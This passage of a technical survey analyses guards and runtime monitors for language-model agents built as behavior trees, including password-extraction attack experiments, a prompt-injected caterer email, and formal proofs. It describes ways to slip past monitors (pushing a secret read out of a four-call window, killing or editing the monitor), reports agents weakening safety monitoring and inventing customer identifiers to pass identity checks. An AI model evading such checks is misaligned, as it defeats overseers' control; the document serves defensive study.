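For the file agent, $K$ contains the states in which every deleted file had the operator's approval. Few real tasks have a $K$ that an engineer could write down in full, so in practice guards use rules that approximate it.

A software agent can usually refuse a call and leave everything as it was, whereas a drone that stops its motors falls. But suppose an agent takes a website offline for an update and must bring it back within ten minutes. If the guard refuses every further call, the site stays down. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) is about obligations of this kind and observes that existing guard models mainly check whether the agent is performing a forbidden action. A guard that only blocks calls cannot make the agent restart the site, but an ordinary subtree with a higher priority can. The subtree again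 needs a margin, so if a restart takes two minutes, it has to take over before the eighth minute ends.

### Guards in code and guards that a model answers

The guard can be ordinary code or another call to a language model. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls these symbolic and neural guardrails, and argues that neural ones cannot provide guarantees because they remain probabilistic. The conclusion is right, but the main reason is that some verdicts will be wrong, even if the model always gives the same verdict for the same input. As with any condition that reads free text, an accurate formal model has to let a neural guard succeed or fail at any time, so no proof can rely on the guard's verdict.

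*AdaGuard* (2026) presents a four-billion-parameter model that reads a record of an agent's behavior and decides whether it complied with a user-written policy. The model was right in 89.3 percent of cases on a dataset its developers built and in 71.8 percent on another benchmark, DynaBench. Its errors included both missed violations and false alarms. The accuracy figures are averages over fixed sets of cases, whereas an attacker can keep trying until the model misses a violation.

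Code can check exactly whether a path lies inside a folder or a payment is below a limit, however the language model justifies the call. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that checking actions in code gives stronger guarantees than filtering text, but requires engineers to write precise specifications by hand. "Delete files only in this folder" is easy to specify, but "Do not send anything confidential" is much harder, so a programmer would probably have to settle for a list of permitted recipients.

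### Six models and a password

Kelley tested a guard of the second kind in 2024. He told six small language models a password in their instructions and told them not to reveal it. He then wrote six questions designed to extract the password and had GPT-4 produce 20 variations of each, which made 120 attacks. The models were much better at recognizing an attack than at resisting one, so Kelley gave the two jobs to different leaves:

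```
Reply (fallback)
├── Refuse (sequence)
│   ├── condition (language model): is the user asking for the prompt or password?
│   └── action: handle the unsafe request
└── Answer (language model: reply to the user)
```

In one version of the tree, the same model did both jobs. In the other, the model that had been best at recognizing attacks, MixTAO, did so for all of them. The table shows the percentage of attacks that failed to extract the password:

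| Answering model | No guard | Same model as guard | MixTAO as guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat 3.5 | 41.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Starling | 71.7 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 23.3 | 97.5 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Instruct | 67.5 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| MixTAO | 24.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Vicuna | 80.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |

When each model guarded itself, the tree raised the defense rate from 23–80 percent to 96–100 percent. One pairing with the supposedly better guard reached only 55.8 percent, with OpenHermes giving away the password 53 times.

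Kelley does not explain this result. As the guard, MixTAO judged the same 120 attacks for every answering model, so it should have let the same ones through each time. OpenHermes leaked the password 53 times, so at least 53 attacks must have got past the guard. When MixTAO answered without a guard, it leaked the password on 91 of the 120 attacks, so at least 24 of any 53 attacks would be among those 91. Yet with the guard in place, it leaked only twice. If the guard behaved the same way both times, its mistakes cannot account for both results, so something else probably differed between the runs.

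A bad guard can also have a high defense rate. Mistral did little better than chance at telling attacks from harmless questions, yet it blocked every leak when it guarded itself. A guard that flagged almost everything as an attack would produce both results, but it would also refuse most ordinary questions. The defense rate doesn't measure those refusals because it counts only attacks.

Kelley concludes that there is strong evidence that behavior trees can provide "safety guarantees" that an untuned model alone cannot. The experiment is good evidence that separating the two jobs helps, but "safety guarantees" is too strong a phrase. Even a perfect score on 120 attacks is compatible with a failure rate of about 2.5 percent, and that assumes future attacks resemble these variations on six questions. The tree's structure guarantees only that if the condition succeeds and the refusal then works,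 the answering model does not run on that tick. If the refusal fails for a technical reason, or the condition returns failure because its model timed out, the fallback moves on to its next child and the answering model responds to the attack. A programmer could avoid both problems by putting Answer in a sequence behind the condition "is this request harmless?", so that an error leads to no answer.

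Two simple changes would protect the password much better. Kelley scored the test by searching each answer for the password, which he had spelled with unusual capitals so that it would not appear by accident. An ordinary node could run the same search and block any answer containing the password before the user sees it. The tree would then score 100 percent by this measure, though an attacker might still get the password spelled backwards. A better change would be to leave the password out of the answering model's prompt and have an ordinary node compare passwords when the agent needs to check one, because the model cannot reveal a secret it has never received.

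### A tree built from logs

Kelley wrote his guard by hand. In *Traversal-as-Policy*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) extract guards from records of what agents have done wrong and combine them with a tree built from what agents have done right, which they call a gated behavior tree. The program follows one path from the root towards a leaf instead of starting again at each tick, so the theorem about sequences does not apply, and safety comes from checks on individual tool calls.

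Each node of the tree is an action macro, a series of tool calls with a common purpose, such as inspecting a failing test and opening the file it refers to. Ordinary code cuts the logs of successful runs into macros at points such as file changes or program starts. A language model then writes a short description of each macro. When the agent runs, its language model proposes the next step in words, and the program compares the proposal with the descriptions of the current node's children. If a description is similar enough, the language model carries out that macro and nothing else. Otherwise, the agent explores freely for a while.

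A run is covered if the program could assign its task to a known family, every step matched a node, and the agent never explored freely. Li and colleagues claim that the tree controls the agent only in covered runs. The general checks on dangerous calls apply in all runs.

Those calls are writes and deletions, starting a program, sending data over the network, and reading sensitive files. Before each one, the system creates a structured record of the kind of action, the file path or network address, details of the program involved, and up to four earlier dangerous calls within the same macro. Li and colleagues call their guards gates, and every gate must approve the call. A code gate applies a rule to the record, for example that the path must be inside the agent's workspace. A classifier gate sends the record and up to 1,000 characters of the content to Llama Guard, a language model that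 classifies text as safe or unsafe.

The paper emphasizes that both kinds of gate are deterministic and that rewording a prompt cannot get around them. This claim is strong for the code gates, which read only facts the sandbox has recorded, but much weaker for the classifier gates. Llama Guard gives the same verdict on the same text, but the agent may have written that text or copied it from an attacker, and harmful content might come after the excerpt it reads.

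When an agent does something unsafe in the sandbox, the system replays the run and shortens it to the smallest series of calls that still causes the violation. A language model uses the resulting contexts to write a new code gate in Python. The system accepts the gate only if it rejects all the unsafe examples and no more than 1 or 2 percent of a sample of harmless ones. Later versions of a gate have to obey a rule, where $D$ is the gate's log of unsafe contexts:

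$$\forall c \in D:\quad g_{\text{old}} \text{ rejects } c \;\Rightarrow\; g_{\text{new}} \text{ rejects } c .$$

Li and colleagues tested this on 18,400 logged contexts, and no version of the system let through a context that an earlier version had rejected. A developer can thus improve the agent without undoing earlier fixes, although the test confirms only that the program follows its own rule.

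The rule also covers less than it seems to. A context includes a hash of the content and the times of the recent calls, so the exact same context will hardly ever recur. A gate protects the user by also rejecting similar contexts, which the rule does not require. If an old gate blocked a whole folder and its replacement blocked only the logged files in it, the formula would still be true. Li and colleagues separately forbid any repair of the tree that weakens a gate. The safest way to comply is to keep the old gate and add the new one beside it, because every call then has to pass both.

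New dangers can get past all the gates. Suppose the agent reads a secret file, writes four harmless files, and then sends the secret to a permitted address. The record holds only the last four dangerous calls, so the read has dropped out by the time the agent sends the data, and a gate that checks for "read a secret, then send" allows it. Moving to another macro also removes the read, since the record covers only the current macro. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gates may miss hazards that depend on a long history, on the meaning of outside content or on hidden side effects, and that new tools require changes to the record.

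They measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software, with GPT-4o, an older model. A violation is any tool call that the sandbox's own monitors flag as unsafe:

| System | Tasks solved | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 34.6% | 14 (2.8%) |
| With general gates only | 38.8% | 4 (0.8%) |
| With the first version of the tree | 50.2% | 2 (0.4%) |
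| With the tree after automatic repairs | 73.6% | 1 (0.2%) |

Success more than doubled and violations almost disappeared, but for different reasons. The general gates, which work without the tree, account for 10 of the 13 violations avoided. The remaining drop from four to one is too small to distinguish from chance. The tree accounts for most of the rise in solved tasks, with help from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which diagnosed failed runs so that the system could add better steps. The final tree covered 86 percent of the tasks. The agent solved 80 percent of those and 33 percent of the others.

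The violation count also depends on the monitors, which define what is unsafe, supply the examples from which the system builds its gates, and score the result. Harm that no monitor detects would not produce a gate or appear in the table.

### Proofs about the guard itself

A guard written in code may pass its tests and still contain a bug that allows a forbidden action, even when the language model makes no mistake. For example, a rule might forbid changes to shipped orders, and the guard might allow a change whenever the order's status is not "shipped". If the database returns no status for a shipped order, the guard allows the change.

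Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their guard in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. The guard stands between the language model and its tools and decides on each call:

$$\text{allow} \iff \text{some permit applies} \;\land\; \text{all requirements hold} \;\land\; \text{no prohibition applies} \;\land\; \text{no check failed with an error.}$$

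The last part deals with the missing order status by counting an absent or malformed fact as an error, and any error blocks the call. The rules can also use temporal logic operators to refer to the past, for instance to require that the agent has looked up this particular order before changing it.

Sankar and colleagues give such rules a mathematical definition separate from the guard's program, then prove that the program reaches the decision the definition prescribes for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developer builds the guard, so checking them adds no delay when the agent runs. Li and colleagues instead test their gates against logged examples, so the tests don't show what the code does with a record unlike any in the log.

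LeanGuard also closes a gap in the file agent, where the language model could swap file A for file B between approval and deletion. Each approval covers one exact call with the arguments the user saw, works only once, and lapses if the relevant data changes. The guard records each permitted call before it runs, so an agent that gets no reply from the payment system cannot pay again while the first payment may still be going through.

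In tests on simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, five models made at least 33 calls that broke the formal rules and changed data when they had no guard, and none when they used LeanGuard. The proof predicts this result, but it assumes that the program reporting the database's state does so correctly and that every call that matters passes through the guard. The theorem would not cover an agent that could open its own connection to the database.

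The proof also does not show that the rules are the right ones. Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft them from each company's written policy and then corrected them by hand. When another model reviewed the conversations, it found apparent breaches of the written policy in 6.5 percent of those where the guard was active and explained its refusals, compared with 9.7 percent of those without a guard. Some of these were the reviewer's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the formal rules left out. In some cases, the guard applied its rules correctly to a false record of the customer's consent. A language model had produced those records from the conversation, so they had the same weakness as the chat approval in the file agent example.

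A guard on tool calls cannot check what the agent says. On a benchmark of attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attempts to manipulate the agent from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but in a configuration that also refused most legitimate changes to data. Attacks whose harm lay in the reply, such as bad advice to a customer, still succeeded in 30 percent of the guarded customer-service and travel cases, compared with 41 percent without the guard. To catch these attacks, the developer must rely on a model that reads text, which will make some errors.

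Proofs like these used to be too expensive for most projects. Yao (2026) writes in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that verified code is still rare in production because of this expense, but that language models can now speed up the work. A guard is a good place to start because it is small. The rules for all three simulated companies, which have 43 tools between them, take up 583 lines. Nobody has to verify the language model whose calls the rules check.

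## Runtime monitors and what they can enforce

Some of LeanGuard's rules refer to the past, such as the rule that an agent must look up an order before changing it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that a single tool call rarely breaks such a rule by itself, because the violation usually depends on the order of several calls. A program that enforces the rule has to keep a record of what has happened so far. Roboticists call such a program a runtime monitor and run it alongside the behavior tree.

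Schirmer (2025), in *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, sets out how monitoring differs from formal verification. A model checker proves a formula $\varphi$ for every run of a model $M$, whereas a monitor checks only the run $\sigma$ that is taking place:

$$\forall \sigma \in \mathrm{runs}(M):\ \sigma \models \varphi \qquad\text{against}\qquad \sigma \models \varphi .$$

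Since $M$ does not appear on the right, nobody has to model the language model, but the monitor gives no assurance about other runs or the rest of the current one.

### From a formula to a verdict

Suppose the file agent must not delete file A before the operator approves it. With the operator $W$ ("weak until"), the rule is

$$\neg\textit{delete}\; W\; \textit{approve}.$$

It means that no deletion happens before the first approval, and that if no approval ever comes, no deletion ever happens.

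A translation program turns the formula into a Büchi automaton, a state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those on which it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often. This rule needs two states, both accepting:

```
waiting   -- neither delete nor approve -->  waiting
waiting   -- approve -->                     approved
approved  -- any event -->                   approved
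```

The automaton's waiting state has no transition for a deletion. In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues (2024) build a monitor from such an automaton. The monitor tracks the set of states the automaton could be in, since the automaton may allow several moves on the same event, and updates this set after each event. If the set is empty, the verdict is "violated". If it contains an accepting state that loops on every event, the verdict is "satisfied". Otherwise the verdict is "undecided".

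The next table follows two runs with the same three events in a different order:

| Step | First run | Possible states | Verdict | Second run | Possible states | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read A | waiting | undecided | read A | waiting | undecided |
| 2 | approve A | approved | satisfied | delete A | none | violated |
| 3 | delete A | approved | satisfied | approve A | none | violated |

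The late approval in the second run changes nothing, because "violated" means that every continuation of the trace breaks the rule, which is how Alpern and Schneider define the violation of a safety property. "Satisfied" means that no continuation can break it. The monitor's test for "satisfied" is simple and can miss cases, so the monitor may keep reporting "undecided" for a formula that can no longer fail.

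The first run ends in "satisfied" only because the rule concerns the first approval. If every deletion needs a fresh approval, the automaton returns to the waiting state after each deletion, so the monitor can never report "satisfied". For most rules about a long-running agent, the most a monitor can report is that no violation has occurred yet.

### Deadlines on a service robot

A monitor cannot report that a robot has failed to do something while the robot might still do it. Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) encountered this limit in *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*. Their service robot drives to a destination and should turn back to its charging station when the battery falls below 30 percent. They required that the battery reading never fall below 20 percent, which is a safety property, and that the robot respond to a low battery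 by setting off for the station.

To give the response a deadline, they wrote the requirements in a timed logic, in which a formula can limit the time until an event. In simplified form, the second requirement became

$$G\,(\textit{driving} \land \textit{battery} \le 30 \;\Rightarrow\; \textit{time until the robot sets off} < \theta).$$

The monitor sets a timer to $\theta$ when it reads a low value during a drive, then subtracts one at every tick. If the timer reaches zero before the command to go to the station appears, the monitor reports a violation. If the command appears first, the monitor resets. The robot's communication software sends the monitor copies of the messages that pass between the leaves and the robot's components, so the engineers did not have to change the tree.

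Colledanchise and colleagues deliberately caused three violations, and the monitors caught all of them. In simulation, they manually set the battery to 10 percent. They also planted a bug that made the condition "battery above 30 percent" succeed down to 20 percent, so the robot set off too late. On a real humanoid robot, someone used a joypad to keep driving it away from the charging station until the battery read 19 percent. These tests show that the method works on a robot, but they don't show how often it would raise false alarms, and the paper doesn't report the overhead.

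In this design the timer counts ticks. If a leaf blocks while it waits for a language model, the ticks stop, so the timer stops too and the deadline never expires. A monitor for such a tree should have its own clock.

### Monitors that the tree can consult

The 2021 monitors report violations, but the tree cannot react to them. Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues introduced contingency monitors, whose verdicts the tree can read and use to change its behavior. They had verified a controller that steered a drone around obstacles on a grid, assuming the drone moves one square at a time. To fly faster, they let the drone move two squares by default and only one if either of two monitors reports a violation.

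One monitor checks that the proposed move does not end on an obstacle. The other checks that the drone never reverses direction from one move to the next, for example

$$G\,(\textit{up} \Rightarrow X\,\neg\textit{down}),$$

where $X$ means "at the next step". A drone one square from its goal overshoots when it moves two squares, turns round, overshoots again, and can continue like this forever. Slowing down at the first reversal breaks the cycle.

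BehaVerify can translate the monitors into the same formal model as the tree, so the model checker nuXmv can check them together. The model checker proved that the drone with the first monitor never enters an obstacle. Without that monitor, it found a counterexample in which the drone crashes. Proving that the drone always reaches its goal was much harder. That proof took about 25 minutes on a nine-by-nine grid, and the team did not complete it for any other grid.

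The overhead was measured as the time taken by 10,000 simulations of 1,000 moves each, minus the time the same program took without monitors. The monitors were about as fast as those from Copilot, a NASA tool, and the number of obstacles accounted for most of the overhead. Copilot's version of the second monitor reported each reversal one step late, after the drone had already made the move it should have shortened. Copilot's developers had documented this delay.

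The design relies on the verified controller to pick the direction. If a language model picked it instead, the drone could hit an obstacle in the next square even if it moved only one square. The first monitor also checks only the square where the move ends, so the drone could fly across an obstacle in between. An engineer would have to make the monitor check both squares and make the drone stay put after a violation. With those changes, the model checker could prove obstacle avoidance for a leaf that may pick any direction.

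### Can a monitor detect a liveness violation?

Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues call their second monitor a liveness monitor, but they state that the formula it monitors is a safety property. No finite trace can refute a liveness property, but this monitor does report violations, because two moves are enough to show a reversal.

A reversal is only a warning sign. A drone can fail to reach its goal without ever reversing, for example by circling the same four squares, and it should turn around if its goal has just moved behind it. The model checker established that avoiding reversals gets this drone to its goal, but only on one grid.

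A monitor for the real property, $G\,F\,\textit{home}$, would report "undecided" after every event, because after any finite flight the drone could either keep reaching its goals or never reach another.

A monitor that contains a model of the system can detect more. NuRV, an extension of nuXmv, builds such monitors, which may be able to report that a goal has become unreachable. The drone, for example, got stuck because its neural network wrongly answered "no move". If the monitor's model specified that the network always gives the same answer to the same four numbers, one repeated state would be enough to show that the drone was stuck for good. The monitor could not draw that conclusion about a language-model leaf that may answer anything, because the next answer might be different. NuRV's monitors are also large. The smallest one that Serbinowska, Tumlin and colleagues generated took up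 26 megabytes, compared with 582 kilobytes for the largest of their own.

### Running the model and reading the flight log

Ingrand's engine, Hippo, executes the formal model itself. When control reaches a leaf, Hippo calls the C++ function that operates the robot and follows the transition that matches the return value. To add a monitor, the engineer writes another automaton that runs in parallel and reads the shared variables. In Ingrand's small example, a video game, the extra automaton flags a player whose triple clicks are too fast for a human.

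Ingrand ran the survey drone's tree on Hippo and injected random faults into the battery level and the localization check, and the drone landed as intended. The faults evidently did not produce the case in which the battery becomes critical on the way to the charging station. He also ran the Nav2 tree with simulated actions. He calls the overhead negligible without giving a measurement, which is plausible for a model with 1,113 transitions and a tick of 100 milliseconds. He suggests running a model with monitors even when it is too large to check in advance.

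Schirmer, who works on drones at the German Aerospace Center, writes the specification in the form of a behavior tree. The leaves of his temporal behavior trees are temporal logic formulas instead of actions, so the tree describes a correct flight. For a landing on a ship, it might require an approach, then hovering above the deck, then a descent. After the flight, one algorithm divides the log into segments and assigns each to a part of the tree, so engineers can see which phase went wrong. A second algorithm finds the smallest change to the log that would make it satisfy the specification. Schirmer tried both on autonomous ship landings.

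Both algorithms run after the flight is over, so neither can prevent anything. For use during flight, Schirmer built monitors in a separate specification language and tested them in real flights, where they were used, among other things, to keep a drone inside a permitted area. He reports that they were effective.

### What the monitor never receives

A monitor's verdict covers only the events that reach it. On the service robot, the battery component sends a reading only when a condition leaf queries it. Ingrand's survey drone stops querying the battery during the flight to the charging station. A monitor attached to the drone in the same way would receive no readings during that flight and report no violation, however low the charge fell. Likewise, a monitor that watches only the file agent's delete tool would miss a file removed by gzip.

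Logs of language-model agents often lack the information a monitor needs to enforce a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applied monitors to existing security benchmarks, concludes that enforcing rules about earlier events requires reliable records of where data came from. For example, a monitor cannot stop payments to accounts named in untrusted emails if the log records the account number but not its source.

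Sometimes a language model writes part of the log. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies exact rules to records with fields such as the recipient and the sensitivity of the data. When the tool call does not supply a field directly, a language model fills it in from the surrounding text. Nguyen and colleagues say their guarantees begin only after this step, so if the model labels a confidential document "public", a rule against sending confidential data outside the company will not apply to it.

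### Refusing a call before it runs

Within these limits, a monitor works the same way for a language-model leaf as for any other leaf. If a rule requires approval for deletions and the log correctly records a deletion without approval, the agent has broken the rule, whatever prompt or sampling led to it. The engineer does not need to list the leaf's possible outputs or estimate how it behaves.

By then, though, the file is gone, so the monitor, like a guard, has to check each call before it runs. *Sapien* (2026), a system for policies over tool calls, uses this rule, where $h$ is the history and $a$ the proposed call:

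$$\text{allow}(h,a) \iff h \cdot a \text{ is the beginning of some permitted sequence.}$$

In the table's second run, the program would block the deletion at step 2, and the agent could try again after the approval at step 3. Sapien rules can also use a language-model classifier to answer questions about meaning, but those rules are only as reliable as the classifier's answers.

According to *VIGIL* (2026), Schneider, co-author of *Defining Liveness*, showed that a monitor that observes a program's execution can enforce only safety properties. Later work let monitors do more than halt the program. Even so, a monitor can enforce a safety property only if it can block the event that would violate it. It can block a deletion, but it cannot stop a battery from running down or a deadline from passing. For those, the tree needs a subtree that acts early enough to prevent the violation.

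The leaf must also be unable to alter the monitor. An agent with command-line access might stop the monitor's process, edit its saved state, or write a false approval into the log. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

Schirmer compares monitors that run on the drone's own computer with monitors that run on a separate one. A monitor on the same computer has direct access to internal data and shares a clock with the system. With separate computers, a failure of one does not affect the other, but the monitor receives less information and is harder to synchronize. Schirmer is concerned with crashes rather than tampering, but the separation would also help against an agent, provided the agent cannot log in to the second computer and every call has to pass through it.

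### An automaton that pays a caterer

*Trident* (2026) presents a system that enforces automata over tool calls. In its main example, a user asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email forwarded by the user's manager, Jane. The agent should do what the email asks, pay the invoice, and let Jane know. Nobody can write out the permitted calls in advance, because the details are in the email. An attacker may also have added a line to the email, such as a request to pay a different account.

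A simplified version of the policy looks like this:

```
start      -- read Jane's email; save the sender -->        email read
email read -- reply, if the recipient is the sender -->     done
any state  -- pay, if the account is from a vendor record,
              the amount is at most $5,000,
              and no payment has been made -->              same state
```

The automaton stores the sender in a register, a variable that it can compare with later calls. The payment rule becomes active only after the agent has looked up the caterer in the company's vendor records. An account number from the email does not satisfy the rule, however convincing the email is. The rule permits one payment, and a second needs the user's approval.

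An ordinary call must pass three policies: an administrator's policy for the whole organization, a narrower one for the task, and the one currently in force. The user can approve exceptions to the last two but not the first. A language model drafts the narrower policies before the agent reads any untrusted text, and a checker confirms that they stay within the administrator's policy.

Trident's developers proved in Lean that every executed call satisfies the administrator's policy, whatever the language models do. The proof assumes that all calls go through the monitor, that tools correctly report where their data came from, and that nobody changes the administrator's policy during the task. The proof covers a mathematical model of the monitor. The developers used a different verification tool to check selected routines in the Python program that implements it.

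Trident was tested with four language models on 45 tasks whose plans depend on what the agent reads. Under attack, it completed between 54 and 74 percent of the tasks, more on average than the other defenses tested. When a person reviewed requests, no tested attack succeeded. These are good results for a system that restricts the agent so tightly, though it left at least a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

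Under this policy, an attacker can still influence the payee and the amount. The email determines which vendor the agent looks up, so an added line could redirect the payment to another of the three vendors on file, though not to an account outside the vendor records. The amount also comes from the email, because no trusted record shows what the caterer is owed, and the automaton only caps it at $5,000. Closing both gaps would require a trusted source for the payee and the amount, such as a purchase order.

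### What blocking costs

When the monitor refuses an agent's call, the agent has to find another way to finish its task, and often it does not. The review by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues reports two results on this, but they look different in the original studies.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk of a future violation from records of earlier runs. Prompting household agents to reconsider when the risk was too high cut their unsafe actions by 65 percent. A stricter version that halted the agent cut unsafe behavior by 94 percent but left more tasks unfinished. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds. According to *ProbGuard*, the agent completed 80.4 percent as many tasks with the monitor as without it, so an agent that finished half its tasks unmonitored would finish about 40 percent with the monitor. Dantas and colleagues instead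 write that the completion rate itself stayed at 80.4 percent.

The second result is less encouraging. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models in 2,970 conversations and counted a task as a safe success only if the database ended up in the right state and the agent broke no rule along the way.

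The verifier was the same language model that proposed the actions, with the policy in its prompt, so it was not a monitor of the kind described above. If it rejected three attempts in a row, the system accepted the last one so that the conversation could continue. Some of the "intercepted" actions may therefore have gone ahead. It is also unclear what the 94 percent measures. In the abstract, it refers to unsafe actions, but in the introduction, it refers to conversations in which the verifier stepped in.

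In most of the unsafe successes, the model invented a customer's identifier to get past the identity check. An ordinary program that compared the identifier with those the agent had retrieved would stop this every time, but it might not help the agent finish the task. After a rejection, the agents completed at most 21 percent of their tasks, and almost none of the harder shop tasks. The verified setups also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The study is therefore better evidence that these models recover poorly from a rejection than that monitors fail to enforce rules.

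Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the second result "Very Low", the lowest of four grades in a scheme borrowed from medicine. This grade means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The evidence comes from one study on one benchmark, without confidence intervals, and nobody had replicated it. They give the same rating to the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings. Information about speed is equally limited. Of the six enforcement systems whose overhead they compare, only one came with a figure in milliseconds, and no study in the review measured how much longer a whole task took.

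Blocking does not have to make an agent less useful. Agent-C, another system in the review, constrains the language model as it writes a tool call so that it can only produce calls that obey the rules. With GPT-5, conformance to the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and the task completion score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. Dantas and colleagues attribute the gain to the agent receiving a permitted alternative instead of a refusal. The evidence for perfect conformance also has their lowest rating, but the idea is easy to apply to an automaton policy because the automaton already lists which calls it would accept next.

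## Probabilities in place of proofs

Guards and monitors can stop an agent from breaking a rule, but they do not show how often it will finish its task. Neither do the proofs that hold for any language-model leaf, since they hold even if the leaf always chooses badly. To estimate how often the whole tree will succeed, an operator can measure how often each leaf succeeds and calculate the tree's success rate from those measurements. Roboticists worked out this calculation in 2014. It is just as easy for a tree with language-model leaves, but the measurements are much less reliable.

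### From the leaves to the root

*Performance Analysis of Stochastic Behavior Trees* (Colledanchise, Marzinotto and Ögren) defines a stochastic behavior tree as one in which every action leaf has a known probability of success and known distributions for the times it takes to succeed or fail. The paper turns each control node into a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Each state marks every child of the node as 1 if it has succeeded, −1 if it has failed or 0 if it has not finished.

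Their example is a robot that searches a table for a set of keys and, if it does not find them, opens and searches a drawer. In Colledanchise and Ögren's textbook, a search of the table takes 5 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.1. Suppose the drawer takes 20 seconds and succeeds with probability 0.8. The fallback above the two searches then becomes this chain:

```
[ 0, 0]  -- table succeeds, 0.1 -->   [ 1, 0]   success
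[ 0, 0]  -- table fails, 0.9 -->      [-1, 0]
[-1, 0]  -- drawer succeeds, 0.8 -->  [-1, 1]   success
[-1, 0]  -- drawer fails, 0.2 -->     [-1,-1]   failure
```

The fallback succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Its parent can now treat it as a single leaf with that probability, so the calculation moves up one level at a time until it reaches the root. If the children succeed or fail independently, the general formulas are

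$$P_{\text{sequence}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{fallback}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i).$$

Searching the drawer first also gives 0.82, but it changes how soon the robot is likely to have the keys:

| Time limit | Table first | Drawer first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10% | 0% |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 80% |
| 25 seconds | 82% | 82% |

Independence is doubtful even here. If the keys have a 0.1 chance of being on the table and a 0.8 chance of being in the drawer, and the robot never overlooks them, it finds them with probability 0.9. The keys are in only one place, so an empty table makes the drawer more likely. The chain should therefore use the probability that the drawer search succeeds after the table search has failed, which is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89.

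The 2014 paper assumes that times are exponentially distributed, so a search that has already lasted a minute has the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun. The textbook adds fixed times, such as those for a robot that needs 10 seconds to open a door but, in 30 percent of attempts, misses the handle and fails after 5 seconds. Both assume that once a leaf returns success or failure, it keeps returning that status until its parent finishes. This excludes the case behavior trees are best known for handling, in which a completed step is undone, such as when somebody takes the ball back out of the gripper.

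Colledanchise and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-armed robot. The robot looks for an object on the floor, in the drawers and in the closet, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, and then tries a one-handed grasp (0.1) and a two-handed one (0.5). The formulas give a success probability of 0.89 for the search, 0.55 for the grasp and 0.49 for the whole task. Searching the drawers before the floor raises the chance of finishing within 100 seconds from about 20 to about 30 percent. In about 80,000 simulated runs, the average times were within 0.2 percent of the calculated ones, although the paper's table prints these errors a hundred times too small. The simulation drew its outcomes from the same distributions used in the calculation, so the agreement confirms the algebra but is not evidence about real grippers.

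For a real robot, the leaf probabilities have to come from experience. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2020) describes a system that logs the successes and failures of every leaf, estimates the probabilities from the log, and uses them to reorder the children of a fallback.

### Twenty steps and two alternatives

Suppose a language-model agent has to complete twenty steps in sequence and gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of completing all of them is

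$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 .$$

To finish 99 percent of its runs, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time, which is about one failure in 2,000 attempts.

A fallback can make up for unreliable leaves. If two alternatives each work 90 percent of the time and fail independently, the tree succeeds 99 percent of the time. If the second fails in half of the cases where the first fails, the tree succeeds 95 percent of the time. If they always fail on the same tasks, the second adds nothing, and the tree succeeds only 90 percent of the time.

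Dependence between failures matters much less in a sequence. If twenty steps each fail in 1 percent of runs, they can cause at most 20 percent of runs to fail, no matter how the failures are related. So at least 80 percent of runs succeed, which is close to the 82 percent that the formula gives. Independence therefore matters far more when a designer adds a second language model as a backup than when they chain many steps together.

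### What 300 clean trials show

A figure such as 99 percent for a leaf's success rate is at best an estimate from testing the leaf and counting its failures. Suppose a leaf passes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops below 5 percent once $p$ exceeds about 0.99 percent. At 95 percent confidence, the engineer can therefore say only that the failure rate is below roughly 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, when there are no failures, this limit is three divided by the number of trials.

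If a task calls this leaf twenty times, and each call fails independently at that limiting rate, at least one call fails in 18 percent of runs. An agent with a perfect test record could therefore still fail that often. To bring the bound for the task down to 1 percent, the engineer would need about 6,000 trials of the leaf without a failure.

The alternative is to test the complete task. If all 300 full runs succeed, the failure rate per run is below about 1 percent at the same confidence. This also takes 6,000 calls, but it requires no assumption about how the twenty calls in a run depend on each other. The runs still have to be independent and similar to those in actual use. The leaf-by-leaf method has the advantage that an engineer who changes one leaf can reuse the measurements of the others, provided those leaves behave the same in the new tree.

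### Does a language-model leaf have a success rate?

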